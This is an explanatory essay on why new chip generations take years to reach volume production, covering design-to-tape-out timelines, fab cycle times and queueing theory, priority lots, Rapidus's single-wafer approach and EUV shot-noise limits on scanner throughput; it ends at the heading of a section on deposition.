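# Physical and economic limits on how fast new generations of computer chips can be manufactured

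## What a hardware generation is and the four delays behind it

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon that carries transistors, the electrical switches a computer uses to calculate and store data. Most companies that sell advanced chips only design them and leave manufacturing to a foundry such as Taiwan's TSMC. The foundry makes many chips together on a wafer, a silicon disc usually 300 mm across, in a factory called a fab. A new chip takes years to get from first specification to delivery in quantity. That time is spent designing the chip, making it in the fab, correcting mistakes, and waiting for new factories and machines to be built.

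A hardware generation is a chip family that clearly outperforms its predecessor through a new design, a new manufacturing process or both. Nvidia's Rubin processors, which followed its Blackwell family in 2026, are a recent example. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) credit Rubin's racks with 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the earlier Blackwell racks. Engineers also make smaller gains within a generation by correcting or tuning a design and manufacturing it again. The industry calls this repeat manufacturing a respin and the resulting version a new stepping.

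Manufacturing processes also have generations, called process nodes, which foundries give names such as "3 nm", "N3P" or "Intel 18A". The number once tracked a real dimension of the transistor, but it has been only a label for decades. On a 3 nm process, the finest parallel wires are more than 20 nm apart, centre to centre. The A in 18A stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre, but the 18 doesn't match any dimension on the chip either. Within one company, a smaller number does mean a newer and usually denser process, though a process can also improve without its number changing. Intel's 18A-P offers 9% more performance than 18A at the same power, according to *Intel's Leading-Edge Buildout Showcases What It Takes*, an analysis by Moor Insights & Strategy, which advises Intel.

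Chips made on the same node can also differ in performance because of their design. Rubin and Jalapeño, OpenAI's first processor, use the same TSMC node and computing dies (single pieces of silicon) of similar size. But Shan and colleagues list 17.5 quadrillion low-precision operations per second for one Rubin die, rated at 900 to 1,150 watts, and 13.4 quadrillion for Jalapeño's die, rated at 700 watts.

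### From specification to shipped chip

OpenAI developed Jalapeño with the chip company Broadcom to run language models that have already been trained. Its timeline is unusually public, which makes it convenient to follow.

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides the route to volume production into thirteen stages, many of them overlapping. The first two consist mostly of planning. Planners set targets for performance, power, silicon area and cost, and compare them with the products rivals will be selling when the chip arrives. Architects then split the chip into blocks and give each one an area, a share of the memory and a connection to the others. Firms also begin talking to suppliers of wafers, memory and packaging at this point, because capacity is scarce and they need to reserve it early.

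Engineers next describe the chip in register-transfer-level code, which specifies how data move between the chip's small internal stores at every tick of its clock. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20–30% of this code is new in most large chips, and the rest comes from earlier designs or from vendors who license ready-made blocks.

Verification, the work of showing that the code does what the specification requires, can take up to 70% of a project's effort. Engineers simulate the design under millions of randomly generated inputs, and for some properties they use software to prove mathematically that the property holds for every possible input. They can fix a bug at this stage by editing the code, but fixing the same bug in finished silicon requires a respin.

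Software then turns the code into logic gates, places the gates on the die and wires them together. This step ties the design to one manufacturing process. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) explains that the foundry's process design kit provides the standard cells and memory blocks for the layout and the design rules it must follow. After final checks of timing, power and compliance with those rules, the design team hands the finished layout to the fab, a step called tape-out.

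Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out, according to OpenAI (2026). Shan and colleagues count about sixteen months because they start from the first hiring in mid-2024 and end with tape-out in November 2025. Both figures are shorter than the one and a half to two years that Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives as the usual time for a custom chip. According to the same article, using AI in design can shorten that time, as can Broadcom's practice of reusing its own logic from one customer's chip to the next.

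Mask making follows tape-out. A mask is a master plate with a pattern that light transfers to the wafer, a process called lithography. A chip needs many masks because the fab builds it up in patterned layers. For the finest layers, fabs use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. At the leading edge, *ZettaLith* (2025), a proposal for a very large AI processor, allows two to three months from the start of data preparation to production-ready masks. A full set costs tens of millions of dollars.

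Wafer processing begins only at this point. Each wafer goes through thousands of steps in which machines add material, print a pattern, cut the pattern into the material, clean the surface and measure the result. The total time a wafer spends in the fab is called its cycle time, which Wong and colleagues estimate at three to four months.

A saw then separates the wafer into individual dies, and a packaging plant mounts them so that they can connect to other components. AI processors need advanced packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in one dense unit. Packaging and testing usually take less time than wafer fabrication. *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022), a doctoral thesis, analyses production in which fabrication alone accounts for more than 75% of the total time. The trade association ECIA gives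 a range of twelve weeks to more than six months for chips in general, including fabrication, assembly, test and transport.

*Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of testing. Bring-up checks whether the design works across its software, voltages and temperatures. Production screening checks every chip for manufacturing defects, which gives the yield, the share of finished chips that work. Qualification runs complete systems under long, stressful loads to see whether they last. A chip can pass bring-up in a laboratory when the other two have barely begun.

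Jalapeño was roughly at that stage in August 2026. OpenAI's engineers had been working with silicon for about three months, so the first chips came back around half a year after tape-out, about as long as the figures for masks and wafer processing suggest. A second stepping, with about 25% more performance per watt, was already in the fab. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reported that production qualification was continuing. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported that the company expected a limited number of systems that year and more in the next, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the planned output only towards the end of 2027. On that schedule, Jalapeño will have taken about three and a half years from the first hires to the bulk of the output. The nine months in OpenAI's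 announcement are about a fifth of that.

Nvidia taped out the packaged Rubin design in October 2025, one month before OpenAI taped out its chip. Rubin was shipping by August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*, and Vera Rubin sales did reach $20 billion that quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). The ten months from tape-out to shipping fit the nine to twelve that Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* gives for a complex chip that needs no respin. Although the Nvidia and OpenAI designs were taped out a month apart, they will reach large volume more than a year apart, so a short design time is a weak guide to when chips will arrive in quantity.

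### Three cases and four delays

Putting a new design on an existing process, developing a new process node, and making more copies of an existing chip take very different amounts of time, but people who ask how fast chips can improve often conflate them. Four delays account for most of the difference.

Design time runs from specification to tape-out and takes roughly one to two years. Cycle time lasts months, but every respin adds another cycle, along with new masks and another round of packaging and testing. Engineers take years to learn a new process, which means bringing a node from its first trial wafers to a yield that makes the chips worth selling. Building capacity, meaning both the fabs and the machines inside them, also takes years.

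| Case | Design time | Cycle time | Time to learn a new process | Time to build capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New design on an existing process | Yes | Yes, once per pass | Little or none | Only where suppliers are already full |
| New process node | Yes, for the chips that will use it | Yes, many times over | Yes | Usually |
| More copies of an existing chip | No | Yes | No | Once spare capacity runs out |

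Jalapeño belongs in the first row. TSMC already knew how to run the process, so OpenAI had to wait for its own engineers to design the chip and then for the fab to manufacture it. Limited capacity could still delay the chip, since it needs memory and packaging that every other AI chip maker also wants.

In 2021 Intel set out to develop five nodes in four years, and the last of them, 18A, has been in production at a new Arizona fab since late 2025. For the next large step, 14A, Moor Insights & Strategy reports that Intel expected to give customers an important process design kit in late 2026, begin risk production of its own products in the second half of 2027, and make chips in volume for outside customers in 2028. In risk production, a fab makes small quantities on ordinary production lines so that engineers can vet the process before anybody depends on it. The delays overlap here because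 customers design their chips while the foundry is still learning the process and installing machines, and a slip in any of these can hold up the rest.

Making more copies of an existing chip needs no new design or process, so while a fab has idle machines, the only delay is the cycle time. That spare capacity is small. The US Semiconductor Industry Association's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022) reports that fabs ran at more than 95% utilisation (the share of a machine's available time in which it is working) during the 2021 shortage, although the industry normally treats anything above 80% as full. Increasing output further required new fabs, which took 18 to 24 months each on average. Shortages can also occur outside the fab. In November 2026 NVIDIA announced agreements with two suppliers to expand the output of substrates, the small boards on which packaged chips sit, at existing factories.

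### Latency and throughput

"Fast" can refer to latency or throughput, and the two are often confused. Latency is the time one item takes to get through a process, and a wafer's latency is called its cycle time. Throughput is the number of items finished per unit of time. A fab can finish a wafer every minute even though each wafer takes four months, because many wafers are in process at once.

A simple equation, Little's law, connects the two. In a factory that is running steadily,

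wafers in progress = throughput × cycle time.

A fab that takes four months to process each wafer and finishes one every minute has about 173,000 unfinished wafers inside it, one for each minute in four months. If the owner builds an identical fab next door, two wafers come out every minute, but the first wafer of a new design still takes four months. Halving the cycle time would bring new designs back in two months, but if the fab still started one wafer a minute, it would produce no more chips per year.

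Real figures show a similar contrast between throughput and lead time. In December 2026 the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* that Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month, or about 72,000 processors. That is one processor every 36 seconds, from a production route that takes most of a year to bring up. Wang warns against confusing gains in throughput with gains in lead time: AI tools have raised equipment throughput by 3–5% in some fab operations, but this need not deliver any particular chip even a day sooner.

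The distinction also applies to whole generations. Tom's Hardware's *Inside the AI accelerator arms race* reports that AMD, Nvidia and the large cloud companies have committed to yearly releases. Each generation takes several years, so the firms overlap their projects. In August 2026, before the first Jalapeño systems had gone into service, OpenAI was well into developing a second generation and had started work on a third. More design teams can make releases more frequent without shortening the time from idea to product. Lessons from chips in use tend to skip a generation because the next design is often too far along to incorporate them.

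### Physical, technical and economic limits

The limits that keep these delays from being shorter are physical, technical or economic. A physical limit is one that no method could overcome, such as the speed of light, which no signal crossing a chip can exceed. A technical limit holds only for today's methods. For example, Wong and colleagues observe that the first stepping of a complex chip rarely goes into production. Engineers need a second attempt because their simulations miss some problems. An economic limit could be overcome with known methods, but nobody finds doing so worth the price.

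Economic limits are easy to mistake for the other two, because it is hard to tell from outside whether a delay is impossible to remove or just too expensive. Negele's *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* examines the steps that take a new processor from tape-out to mass production on an existing node, and concludes that firms could probably go faster if they spent more than is currently economic. Economic limits change with the market. If a three-month delay now costs billions of dollars, as Wong and colleagues say, firms have reason to pay for speed they would once have considered too expensive.

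Claims of a physical limit need a different kind of care, because many of them apply to one method and not to the result. Suppose that chemistry fixes the rate at which a film of a certain material grows on the wafer at a given temperature. That rate is a physical limit on the recipe but only a technical limit on making the chip, because another material might grow faster, a hotter furnace might work, or a different transistor might not need the film.

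## Why a wafer spends months in the factory

The chip industry measures a wafer's progress through the fab in days per mask layer. A mask layer, as ECIA defines it, includes every process step from one printing of a pattern to the next. So

cycle time = number of mask layers × days per mask layer.

Fabs take an average of 1 to 1.5 days per layer, according to an article in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering from before 7 nm chips went into volume production in 2018. Robert Leachman, who studies fab operations at the University of California, Berkeley, put the best fabs at 0.8 days. At those rates, a chip with 80 layers takes 80 to 120 days, or 64 days in one of the best fabs.

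| Process node | Mask layers | Days at 0.8 per layer | Days at 1 per layer | Days at 1.5 per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 40–50 | 32–40 | 40–50 | 60–75 |
| 14 and 10 nm | 60 | 48 | 60 | 90 |
| 7 nm (forecast) | 80–85 | 64–68 | 80–85 | 120–128 |
| 5 nm without EUV (forecast) | 100 | 80 | 100 | 150 |

Layer counts rose this steeply because the 193 nm light that fabs used before EUV could no longer print the finest patterns in one exposure. Engineers split each of these patterns between two or more masks and printed the parts separately. Printing and etching a layer twice roughly doubles the time it takes, and one of the more elaborate schemes needs about 60 operations for a single layer. EUV can print many of these patterns in one pass. Michael Lercel of ASML, which makes EUV machines, expected it to cut at least a month from the cycle time at 7 nm. TSMC and Samsung later used EUV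 at 5 nm, so the last row of the table doesn't describe their processes.

More recent figures give the time for the whole wafer. Ishimaru gave nearly six months for advanced logic chips in *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing* (January 2024). Koike (2025) gave 120 days as the standard for a conventional production line, and Wong and colleagues (2026) estimated three to four months. Ishimaru and Koike are executives at Rapidus, a Japanese foundry that hopes to win customers by being faster, so they have a reason to choose a slow baseline. But 120 days is within Wong and colleagues' range. The old rule of thumb of 1 to 1.5 days per layer also still seems to work, since 120 days would then correspond to 80 to 120 layers, which is plausible for a leading-edge chip.

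Lithography machines, called scanners, went from processing about 100 wafers an hour to 275, according to Semiconductor Engineering, but cycle times still grew. At either speed, the scanner spends less than a minute on each wafer, while each layer takes a day or more to complete.

### Where the time goes

Wafers travel in lots of up to 25, inside sealed boxes that hang from vehicles on an overhead track. In a large fab the track can be 10 km long and carry several hundred vehicles. Each lot's time in the fab consists of raw process time, transport, waiting for a batch to fill, and queueing for a machine that is busy or broken.

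Fab managers track the X-factor, the ratio of a wafer's actual cycle time to the time it would need if it never had to wait. A thread on the industry forum SemiWiki, *Durations of process steps*, discusses how a day and a half per layer breaks down. A contributor there who had studied the economics of cycle time for the research consortium SEMATECH gave an X-factor of 2.5 to 3.5, which means wafers spend about 60–70% of their time waiting. A reader with fab experience, commenting on the Semiconductor Engineering article, named 2 to 3 as a common target, which would make the share 50–67%. These are practitioners' estimates, since fabs keep their actual cycle times secret. By either estimate, wafers spend at least half of their time waiting.

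Even the empty-fab time can include some waiting, because most machines work on one wafer at a time and the lot moves on only when all 25 are finished. Leachman gives the example of a scanner that needs one minute per wafer. It can still be 45 minutes before the robot takes the lot away, and any given wafer sits in the box for most of that time.

Batching adds a different kind of wait. Some furnaces heat many wafers at once, because growing or depositing a film there can take hours and treating one wafer at a time would be wasteful. Suppose a furnace holds four lots and one lot arrives every hour. The first lot waits three hours for the furnace to fill, and the average wait is an hour and a half. All four lots then reach the next machine together, so three have to queue there too.

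Transport time is harder to separate out, even with a fab's own records. *Rethinking Cycle Time Drivers in High-Mix Semiconductor Fabs*, a 2026 study by the fab software supplier INFICON, counted transport as waiting and recommended that future studies track transport time and the behaviour of batch machines separately.

### Why queues grow so quickly

A machine with enough capacity for all its work can still have a long queue. If lots arrived at even intervals and each took the same time, a machine could be busy 99% of the time and no lot would wait. In practice, two lots sometimes arrive together, or one takes longer than usual. The machine can't recover time it spent idle earlier, so the lots behind are delayed too.

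Little's law holds for a single machine and its queue as well as for a whole fab, which makes it possible to calculate how long the wait will be. In symbols the law is

L = λT,

where L is the average number of lots present, λ (lambda) is the number that arrive per unit of time, and T is the average time each lot stays.

Suppose that lots arrive at one machine at random and that the machine needs an average time t for each. Suppose also that process times vary so irregularly that the time a lot has already spent on the machine gives no clue to how much longer it will take. A new arrival finds L lots ahead of it on average, counting the one on the machine. It has to wait for each of them and then needs time t itself, so

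T = Lt + t.

Little's law allows us to replace L with λT:

T = λtT + t.

The product λt is the utilisation, u. If four lots arrive every five hours and each takes an hour, the machine is busy 80% of the time. Solving for T gives t/(1 − u), and subtracting the process time itself leaves the average wait, W:

W = t × u/(1 − u).

The British mathematician John Kingman published a more general approximation in 1961, which covers arrivals and process times that are more regular or less regular than these:

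W ≈ t × u/(1 − u) × (cₐ² + cₛ²)/2.

Here cₐ is the standard deviation of the time between arrivals divided by its average, and cₛ is the same ratio for process times. Both are 0 when the times never vary and 1 in the random case above. When the last term, the variability factor, equals 1, the waits are as follows, measured in process times.

| Utilisation | Average wait, one machine | Wait plus processing, one machine | Average wait, five identical machines sharing a queue |
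|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 4 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 19 | 20 | 3.5 |

Raising a machine's utilisation from 80% to 90% increases output by an eighth but more than doubles the wait. Raising it to 95% doubles the wait again. No machine can reach 100% under these conditions, because the queue would grow without end.

The column for five machines helps explain why real fabs have X-factors of around 3 rather than 10 or 20. Fabs own several machines for most steps, and a lot can go to whichever is free first. With five machines, one slow lot holds up only a fifth of the capacity. At 90% utilisation, waiting and processing together take 2.5 process times, the low end of the range practitioners report. Many machines also run well below the utilisation of the busiest ones.

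Variability affects the wait as much as utilisation does. Halving the variability factor at 90% utilisation cuts the wait from 9 process times to 4.5, about the same as reducing utilisation to 82%, but without losing output. Fabs therefore work on scheduling software and on measurements that catch a drifting process early. Equipment makers also combine two steps, such as deposition and etching, in one machine, which removes the queue between them.

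### What makes a fab worse than an ordinary factory

A wafer returns to the same groups of machines for every layer, unlike a car on an assembly line, which passes each station once. Engineers call this re-entrant flow. Semiconductor Engineering cites a Berkeley estimate that a fab starting 50,000 wafers a month needs about 50 scanners. Lots on their third layer queue for those scanners alongside lots on their seventieth. If a lot waits two hours for a scanner and makes 80 visits, it spends almost a week in that queue alone. When a broken machine restarts, it releases a cluster of lots that travels on to the next machines and later returns to the first one.

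Breakdowns are common because the machines have to be so precise. Most are small deviations that staff have to correct before the machine can continue, according to contributors to jms_embedded's thread. Suppose a machine that can process one lot an hour breaks down for ten hours. If 0.8 lots arrive every hour (80% utilisation), eight lots are waiting when it restarts. It then reduces the backlog by only 0.2 lots an hour, so clearing it takes 40 hours. At 90% utilisation it takes 90 hours, and at 95% it takes 190. Ten separate one-hour stoppages lose the same amount of machine time, but each leaves a backlog only a tenth as large, so cycle time depends on the length of each repair as well as the total time lost.

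Product mix adds more variability. A fab that makes one memory chip for years can tune its line to keep the most expensive machines almost always busy with little extra delay. A foundry makes many products at once, each with its own settings and sequence of steps. Process times differ from lot to lot, machines pause to change settings, and which machine is busiest may change from month to month.

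INFICON compared the theory with about 2,200 weekly observations, grouped by machine type, from a year and a half of records at a real fab that makes many different products. Variability in process time had the strongest overall correlation with cycle time, but at 0.13 it accounted for less than 2% of the variation. For individual machine types, the correlation ranged from −0.24 to 0.83. Utilisation had a correlation of −0.10, so busier machines tended to have slightly shorter cycle times, the opposite of what the formula predicts.

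This is weaker evidence against the formula than it may seem. INFICON found that some machines get extra staff when they become busy, which shortens the wait just when the formula predicts it should grow. On machines that process batches, changes in product mix change run times and utilisation together. Because managers were also working to keep queues short, the records don't isolate the effect of utilisation. They are still a good reason not to predict a particular fab's cycle time by putting its average utilisation into Kingman's formula.

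### Priority lots

A fab can speed up one lot, known as a hot lot, by moving it to the front of every queue. Koike's slides give 50 days for a "super hot" lot on a conventional line and 120 days for a standard lot. Both go through the same process on the same machines, so most of the 70 days saved must have been waiting. Those 70 days are 58% of the standard time, close to the share of waiting that the X-factor suggests.

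One chip designer in the SemiWiki thread reported paying TSMC $2.5 million extra to get a 5 nm lot ten days sooner. That was less than a fifth of what the chip's masks cost, and the designer thought it worth paying to meet a date promised to an important customer. TSMC offers only a few of these faster slots a month.

A factory can give priority to only a few lots, because priority shifts the waiting to other lots rather than removing it. If lots arrive at random at a single machine that is busy 90% of the time, they wait 9 process times on average. Giving 5% of lots priority cuts their wait to about 0.9 process times and raises the other lots' wait to 9.4, which other customers would hardly notice. If half of the lots have priority, those wait 1.6 process times and the rest wait 16.4. The average across all lots is 9 in both cases.

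In practice the other lots lose more than this, because fabs also keep machines idle so they are free when a very hot lot arrives. According to the same chip designer, other products on the line stop to let the lot pass, and the output of the whole line drops. A fab can therefore rush the first samples of a new design, or a corrected version, but it can't rush a whole product line.

### Rapidus and single-wafer processing

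Rapidus is trying to make every lot faster by using machines that process one wafer at a time for every step. A conventional line also uses batch machines, mostly for growing oxide and depositing some films. Rapidus was founded in 2022 with heavy support from the Japanese government and has built a fab in Chitose, Hokkaido. Its 2 nm process derives from one developed by IBM, as Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* explains.

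This should save time because lots no longer wait for a furnace to fill, or leave it in clusters that create queues at later steps. The fab can also use smaller lots without running furnaces half empty, so each wafer spends less time waiting for the others in its lot. Slides from Ishimaru (2024) show simulated cycle times 40% shorter with single-wafer machines and lots of 25 wafers, and 60% shorter with lots of 13. The simulation comes from a paper that Koike, now Rapidus's chief executive, presented in 2000, when chips had far fewer layers.

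In August 2025 Koike promised 50 days for standard lots, down from 120, and 15 days for the highest-priority lots. The slides describe this as a concept and attribute the figures to the company's own research. *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*, an assessment by the analyst firm Futurum Group, reports a slightly more modest operational goal of halving total turnaround time.

Shorter queues alone can't produce the 15-day figure. With an X-factor of 2.5 to 3.5, a wafer that takes 120 days on a conventional line would still need 34 to 48 days in an empty fab. Finishing an ordinary lot in 50 days would leave little time for queueing, and finishing one in 15 would require the process to run at least twice as fast. For a chip with 80 to 120 layers, 15 days allows 3 to 4.5 hours per layer, including deposition, printing, etching, cleaning and measurement. Rapidus would have to eliminate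 long furnace steps and most of the time wafers spend waiting for others in their lot, and keep machines free for the highest-priority lots.

Single-wafer processing also has drawbacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*, some of the machines have lower throughput than batch machines and the equipment is more complex and expensive, which could lengthen cycle times. Suppose a furnace treats 100 wafers in four hours, or 25 an hour, and a single-wafer machine needs five minutes per wafer, or 12 an hour. The fab then needs more than two of the new machines to replace one furnace. If it buys too few, they run close to full utilisation and wafers queue again.

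Koike was involved in an earlier attempt at this, Trecenti, a joint venture that Hitachi and the Taiwanese foundry UMC set up in Japan in 2000. It ran an entire fab on single-wafer machines. The company reported in Semiconductor Digest that its processing times were a half to a third of those at other foundries. It was then making 7,000 wafers a month and planned to reach 40,000. A new fab so far below its planned output may have had short queues whatever machines it used, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the time saved came from single-wafer processing. UMC and Hitachi later ended the partnership, according to PowerPulse's *UMC and Hitachi halt Trecenti joint venture*, and Hitachi kept the fab for its own chips.

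Rapidus had working 2 nm transistors on 10 July 2025, twelve days after the first lot entered its pilot line (Converge Digest, 2025). This suggests that the machines can move a wafer along quickly, but it is weak evidence of how long a finished processor takes in a full fab. Testing transistors doesn't require all the layers of wiring in a finished processor, and the first lot in a new fab has almost no other lots to queue behind.

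Rapidus still faces the harder test of installing and verifying its fast-turnaround machines, transport system and production control on the pilot line. The plan that Japan's economy ministry approved, set out in METI's *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* (2026), schedules this work for the fiscal year to March 2027. In November, 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026) cited people familiar with the project who said Rapidus had not managed to make usable SRAM, the fast memory built into every processor, and was at least several months behind plan. EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026) reported the company's reply that it was still aiming to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027.

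In December the company postponed part of that plan. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) reports that standard chips are still due between October 2027 and March 2028, but high-performance AI chips will follow in fiscal 2028 or later. The stated reason is that customers want more performance, so the design kit for those chips needs more work. The delay doesn't show that single-wafer processing is slow, but nobody can tell whether it achieves a 50-day cycle time under load until the fab is running at volume. Even with a very short cycle time, Rapidus would still have had to get the memory cells to work.

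### How much spare capacity would save

Ordinary fabs could shorten their queues without new technology if they owned more machines than they need. Lercel told Semiconductor Engineering that a fab at very low utilisation can run at raw process times.

A wafer that takes 120 days in a fab at 90% utilisation, with an X-factor of 3, spends 40 days being processed and 80 days waiting. If the owner adds an eighth more machines without starting more wafers, utilisation falls to 80%. Based on the one-machine figures, the wait then falls by five-ninths to about 36 days, and the cycle time falls to 76 days. At 50% utilisation, the wait would be 9 days and the cycle time 49 days, about what Koike gives for a super hot lot on a conventional line, but the fab would need 80% more machines than at 90% for the same output.

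These savings are somewhat too high because the calculation treats all waiting as queueing. Extra machines don't shorten a trip along the track, and each furnace takes longer to fill when the lots are split among more furnaces. If a quarter of the 80 days were transport and batching, an eighth more machines would save 33 days instead of 44.

On these assumptions, a wafer spends 60 to 80 of the 120 days waiting for machines. Spare capacity could remove most of that wait, and a modest amount would save a month or more. This part of the delay is economic, since fabs know how to avoid it but choose not to pay for idle machines. The extra machines shorten the wait only if they stay partly idle. If the fab uses them to start more wafers, utilisation climbs back to 90%, and the fab makes more chips but each one takes about as long as before.

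## What physics demands of each processing step

If a wafer never had to wait, its time in the fab would be the total length of its process steps. Physical limits matter most in the steps that print a pattern, add material, remove material or heat the wafer.

### Exposure and shot noise

Before printing a layer, the fab coats the wafer with resist, a film whose solubility changes where light hits it. The dose is the light energy that reaches each unit of area. A scanner prints faster at a lower dose, but light arrives as separate photons, and a low dose delivers too few to form every feature reliably.

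EUV photons are scarce because each one carries so much energy. Shintake (2024), in *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?*, gives 92 electronvolts, 14 times as much as a photon of the older ultraviolet light, so the same dose contains a fourteenth as many photons. A dose of 30 mJ/cm² is 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per square nanometre, and 92 electronvolts is 1.47 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, so

photons per nm² = (3 × 10⁻¹⁶) / (1.47 × 10⁻¹⁷) ≈ 20.

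About 2,000 photons therefore land on a feature 10 nm square. According to SemiWiki, a resist film 20 nm thick absorbs only about 10% of them, or roughly 200, and the rest pass through without effect.

Photons arrive independently, so the number absorbed varies from one feature to the next. Engineers call this variation shot noise. If a feature absorbs n photons on average, the standard deviation is √n and the relative variation is √n/n = 1/√n, or about 7% for 200 photons.

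ASML specifies that its NXE:3400C scanner, from 2019, processes at least 170 wafers an hour (one every 21 seconds) at a dose of 20 mJ/cm² and 135 (one every 27 seconds) at 30 mJ/cm². If exposure time is proportional to dose, each 10 mJ/cm² takes about 5.5 seconds, and moving and aligning the wafer takes another 10 seconds. The first and last speeds in the table apply this estimate to other doses.

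| Dose (mJ/cm²) | Photons absorbed in a 10 nm square | Relative noise | Wafers per hour, NXE:3400C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 | 10% | about 195 |
| 30 | 200 | 7% | 135 |
| 60 | 400 | 5% | about 85 |

The difference between 7% and 10% matters because a chip has many features. A large chip can have ten billion contacts, the small vertical connections between layers, and one missing contact may ruin it. Suppose a contact fails to open when it absorbs less than half the average number of photons. At 30 mJ/cm², that is a shortfall of seven standard deviations, which happens about once in a trillion contacts according to *Shot noise* (2018), a history of the subject. With a more sensitive resist that prints at 15 mJ/cm², the shortfall is only five standard deviations, which happens once in 3.5 million contacts. The average number of failed contacts per chip therefore rises from 0.01 to almost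 3,000. These rates assume that photon counts follow a bell curve. Exact Poisson statistics give lower rates at both doses but a steeper rise between them. Shintake cites a limit of three failures per 100 billion contacts for mass-producing logic chips.

Smaller features make the problem worse. If a feature has width δ and the resist is as thick as the feature is wide, the number of photons absorbed is

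n = (dose / photon energy) × δ² × αδ,

where α is the fraction of light absorbed per unit of thickness. Solving for the dose gives

dose = n × photon energy / (αδ³).

Researchers at IBM derived this relationship in 1976, when X-rays were expected to replace visible and ultraviolet light. Shrinking a feature to 0.7 times its width triples the dose needed to keep the noise the same. If chemists can make the thinner resist absorb the same fraction of the light, the dose only has to double.

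A higher dose can't remove all the randomness. Each absorbed photon knocks loose electrons that cause much of the chemical change, and their number and paths also vary. In the model from SemiWiki's *How Secondary Electrons Worsen EUV Stochastics*, electron noise becomes the larger problem at high doses, so each further increase helps less. The reactive molecules in the resist are also unevenly distributed, which adds to the shot noise, as *A Comparison of the Spatial Statistics of Random and Defined-Sequence Photoresist Films* (2024) explains. High doses can also cause defects. EUV light turns the hydrogen in the scanner into a plasma that erodes the resist, and SemiWiki suggests that the slower scan used for a higher dose gives the plasma more time to do so.

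### How fast scanners deliver the light

A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm², so a dose of 30 mJ/cm² comes to 21 joules. The source produces far more than this, but most of it never reaches the wafer. Ordinary lenses absorb EUV light, so scanners use mirrors, and even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light. Shintake calculates that ten mirrors reflecting 65% each pass 1.3% of it. A 600 W source would then deliver 8 W to the wafer, enough for 21 joules in under three seconds.

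A current scanner, the NXE:3800E, takes about 16 seconds per wafer, which is longer than the theoretical minimum. Some of the extra time comes from light lost at the mask and elsewhere. The rest is mostly mechanical, because the stage carrying the wafer has to accelerate, slow down and turn around for each of roughly a hundred exposures.

Using fewer mirrors would reduce the loss of light. Shintake proposes a four-mirror scanner that would pass 18% of the light but couldn't print patterns as fine as today's machines. In *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography*, Es'kin, Ivanov and Martynova (2026) simulate an unbuilt design that would keep 50–60% of the light leaving the mask, compared with less than 15% in conventional optics, and would also print finer patterns. Both proposals suggest that better engineering could avoid much of the loss, though no known mirror coating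 comes close to reflecting all EUV light.

ASML has mostly relied on stronger light sources. Its first prototype, in 2010, had a one-watt source, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. By 2018 the source had reached 250 W, enough for 125 wafers an hour, and in April 2025 the company demonstrated 1,000 W. Van Gerven's *ASML's high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools* reports that the NXE:3800E processes more than 220 wafers an hour at 30 mJ/cm², up from 160 for its predecessor. An ASML executive expects about 330 by the end of the decade, according to CGTN (2026). The product roadmap in Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* is slower, with 300 in 2030–2031 and 330 in 2032–2033.

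TechSpot links the figure of 220 wafers an hour to a 600 W source and 330 to a 1,000 W source. Power would rise by two-thirds but output by only half, as one would expect if moving the wafer takes part of the time. Chipmakers could also use the extra light to raise the dose, and will probably have to for smaller features. The EXE:5200B, one of ASML's High-NA scanners, which print finer patterns by collecting light over a wider angle, is rated at 175 wafers an hour at 50 mJ/cm². *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026) gives a figure of 135 from acceptance testing, the same figure Tom's Hardware lists for patterns that span two stitched exposures.

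Scanners in fabs process fewer wafers per hour than they are rated for. ASML slides on EUV Litho's website (2023) show a record of just over 3,000 wafers in a day for a machine rated at 160 an hour. That averages 125 an hour, or 78% of the rating. Chen (2026), in *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, argues that typical output is below 100 wafers an hour, based on how many scanners the memory maker SK hynix ordered. This evidence is weak because it depends on a guess about how many of those scanners will go to one product.

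Higher doses add little to the time needed to finish a single wafer. If each exposure takes 16 seconds, a wafer with 100 mask layers spends less than half an hour under the scanner in total, and tripling every dose would add about an hour at most. Spreading the resist, baking it and developing the pattern all take longer than the exposure. Shot noise therefore affects how many wafers a fab can print with its existing scanners, and the cost of each wafer, far more than how soon a wafer can be finished.

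### Deposition, one layer at a time

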